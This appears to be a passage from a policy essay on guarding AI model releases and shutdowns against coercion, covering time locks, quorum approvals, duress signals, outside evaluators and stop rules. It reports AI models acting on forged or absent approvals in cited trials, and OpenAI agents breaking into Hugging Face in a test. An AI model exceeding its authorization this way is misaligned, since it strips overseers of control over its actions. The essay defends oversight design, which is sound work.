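A 72-hour time lock is tolerable for a release that happens a few times a year. If it applied to every step of an agent that takes 2,000 steps a day, 6,000 steps would be waiting at any time. A sequence of 100 steps, each dependent on the one before, would take 300 days.

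*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, addresses this problem by limiting how many actions an agent can have on hold and refusing any beyond that. The agent in this example would reach a limit of 100 in a little over an hour.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could reverse them, then blocking some automatically, allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person, so that people don't approve requests by reflex. If one step in a thousand needed approval, the agent would produce two requests a day, and someone could examine both properly. The method depends on sorting the steps correctly, and a coercer would try to get a dangerous step classified as routine.

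Some steps don't need a delay because the system can undo them. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of a file or database before an agent changes it. A saved copy can't undo effects outside the system, such as a payment or an email, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

### A receiver the coercer cannot watch or command

SOE ignored its radio operators' missing security checks partly because the staff judging them had so much to lose. An AI laboratory has a similar conflict of interest if its own security team receives the duress signal just before an important release. An outside body receiving the signal needs its own communications link, the power to stop the release machine, and instructions agreed in advance. The evaluators now working inside laboratories could receive the signal, but their published terms don't give them the power to stop a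 release.

Stopping a release may reveal that somebody signalled. Suppose a coercer thinks there is a 50% chance that his victim used the duress code, and the outside body stops a random quarter of releases even when nobody signals. If it stops this one, his estimate rises to 80%. Random holds therefore hide the signal rather poorly. The outside body could instead interview every approver in private before every release, so that an interview wouldn't reveal a signal. If someone was a hostage, it would still have to choose carefully when to cancel the release.

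*Identity-Bound Governance* uses signed records to trace every approval to a named person, which discourages dishonest approvers. But a coercer who can see the record can check whether his victim obeyed, just as he could with a receipt for a vote. A laboratory could have the outside body keep the names of those who approve or cancel sealed until the danger has passed. The outside body's record of duress signals would also protect an approver if the laboratory later accused them of acting freely.

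### Evidence from outside the system under review

Bybit's signers all relied on one falsified display. In the illustrative design, an outside evaluator could help avoid this by running its own tests on a copy of the model and sending the results directly to the approvers. The evaluator would include the file's fingerprint so the approvers could confirm that the tests covered the same weights.

Such an evaluator needs a lot of access and reliable tests. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the necessary evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors don't yet exist. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill this gap because, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no detailed standards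 for what auditors must test.

Independent evidence can therefore expose a false report about something evaluators know how to measure. It gives much less protection if nobody has a good test for the danger.

### A lock on the machine that acts

Approval rules matter only if the machine that carries out an action blocks it without approval. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested AI models in situations where an action required signed approval. Claude never chose the action that relied on a false approval when too few signers were compromised to produce a valid one. When enough were compromised, it chose that action in 40% of trials with one required signer and 33.3% with two.

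Another model, Nemotron, proposed protected actions in 40% to 50% of trials in several cases where a valid approval could not be forged. Requiring more signatures made approvals harder to forge, but it didn't make the model wait for approval. The software tool that performs the action has to check the approval itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes a common format for this check that ties permission to one exact action.

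The release machine should hold the only key that can decrypt the model weights for publication. If 40 engineers can copy the unencrypted file, a coercer has 40 ways around the five approvers. The controls proposed in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues would close many of these routes by limiting outgoing data and allowing only signed code near the weights.

A release gate also doesn't stop the laboratory from using the model internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal use as well as public releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so under a release gate the five approvers would not have received a request.

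### What three days cost

A laboratory that waits may lose customers to a rival. Suppose one proposed release in 1,000 results from coercion or deception, a three-day wait exposes half of those cases, and a bad release does $10 billion of harm. The wait is then worth $5 million per release, or about $1.7 million a day. A laboratory that would lose $2 million a day by waiting would save money by skipping the wait, although other people would bear much of the $10 billion in harm.

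These figures are invented. The laboratory plans releases weeks ahead, so it can usually avoid most of the cost by starting the clock while staff prepare the announcement. Any late change to the file would restart the clock, which gives the laboratory a reason to finish its work early.

The objection is stronger during an attack. If criminals are breaking into hospitals with a new AI tool, defenders may need a better model that afternoon. The laboratory could let them use the model on its own computers, where it can withdraw access, and keep the 72-hour wait for publishing weights. This won't help a hospital that can't send its data to an outside company. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

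### Overrides

An emergency route that shortens the wait should be harder to use than the ordinary one, or a coercer will demand it. For example, all five approvers together might be able to shorten the wait to 24 hours, but only after the outside body had interviewed each of them in person. A gunman would gain little from this route, but a blackmailer who already controlled all five could use it to shorten the wait, so the outside body would need the right to refuse.

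The laboratory could still let one person immediately cut a model's internet connection, because someone trying to steal the weights would gain nothing by forcing her to do it.

### Forced refusals and forced cancellations

Some coercers want to prevent an action. A criminal might use a stolen account to run a model and threaten the people who could shut it down. If any approver can cancel any pending action, he only has to force one of them to cancel the shutdown.

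Shutdowns therefore need different rules from releases. The table shows one possible set. The last column assumes that the coercer tries all five approvers and has an independent 10% chance of forcing each one.

| Act | Approvals needed | Wait | What a coercer must do to block it | His chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model | 1 of 5 | None | Silence all five | 0.001% |
| Make an urgent repair | 2 of 5 | None | Make four refuse | 0.05% |
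| Restart a model or release weights | 3 of 5 | 72 hours | Make one cancel | 41% |

A coercer could disguise a harmful change as an urgent repair, so the repair route should accept only changes that remove access or restore an earlier approved version. A repair that needs new code would have to take the slower route, where a single forced cancellation could block it. To limit that risk, the four other approvers and the outside body could together overturn a cancellation after another 72 hours.

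*AARM* recommends refusing an action if approval doesn't arrive in time. This is sensible for a release, but a coercer could block a security repair by keeping approvers away from their phones. An urgent request that gets no answer should go to another approver before it expires.

Hardware can make refusal permanent. Some of the chips that Petrie and Aarne describe would disable themselves for good when they detected tampering. That would stop a thief from using them, but someone who wanted to shut down a laboratory could trigger the response on purpose.

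### Why stopping should be easier than starting

As with payments, stopping something by mistake usually does less harm than starting it by mistake, because a laboratory can restart a suspended model but can't recall published weights. Letting one person stop a release also lets approvers raise doubts more safely, because they don't have to prove that something is wrong before they pause it.

The rule fails when stopping a model would itself do serious harm. If a hospital relies on a model to monitor patients, suspending it without a replacement could kill someone, so the hospital needs a backup before anyone gets the power to stop the model alone. Deleting the only copy of a model's weights can't be reversed, so it should require a quorum and a waiting period. Repeated short suspensions can also amount to a permanent ban, which a coercer could bring about by forcing a different approver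 to suspend the model each week.

Some designs deliberately make a running system harder to stop. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a vote on whether a deployed agent may run, with separate thresholds so that support must clear an extra margin before the agent starts. Such gates normally require less support to keep an agent running than to start it, which prevents small changes of opinion from switching it on and off. Because a dangerous agent could keep running after losing the support needed to start it, the laboratory would need a separate emergency stop that didn't depend on the vote.

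### Power in the hands of five people

In this design, three people can publish something that affects everyone, and one can hold up a whole company. An approver could use that power to demand a promotion, or to delay a product that competes with a friend's. Fixed terms would limit this abuse, as would requiring approvers to explain each cancellation to the outside body. Drawing the five approvers at random from a larger pool before each release would make it harder to win them over in advance, but the laboratory would have to train and protect everyone in the pool.

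The approvers might also entrench themselves. Petrie and Aarne note that an update to their chips could change the rules for accepting later updates. A quorum could use such an update to exclude its opponents or lower the threshold. Changes to the voting rules should therefore require more signatures and a longer wait than ordinary decisions.

Governments could hold the signatures instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states might set the chip's rules. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such signatures could guarantee states a lasting say in how people use AI. This would make it harder for one government to impose its will, but people without a government willing to represent them would still have no say.

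For autonomous weapons, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes work on rules that require several people's authorization and limit how much force one person can command. The limit on force would restrict what the signers could order even if a coercer or a conspiracy controlled enough of them to approve an order. A laboratory could limit its approvers in the same way, for example by letting them release only models that had passed an outside evaluation.
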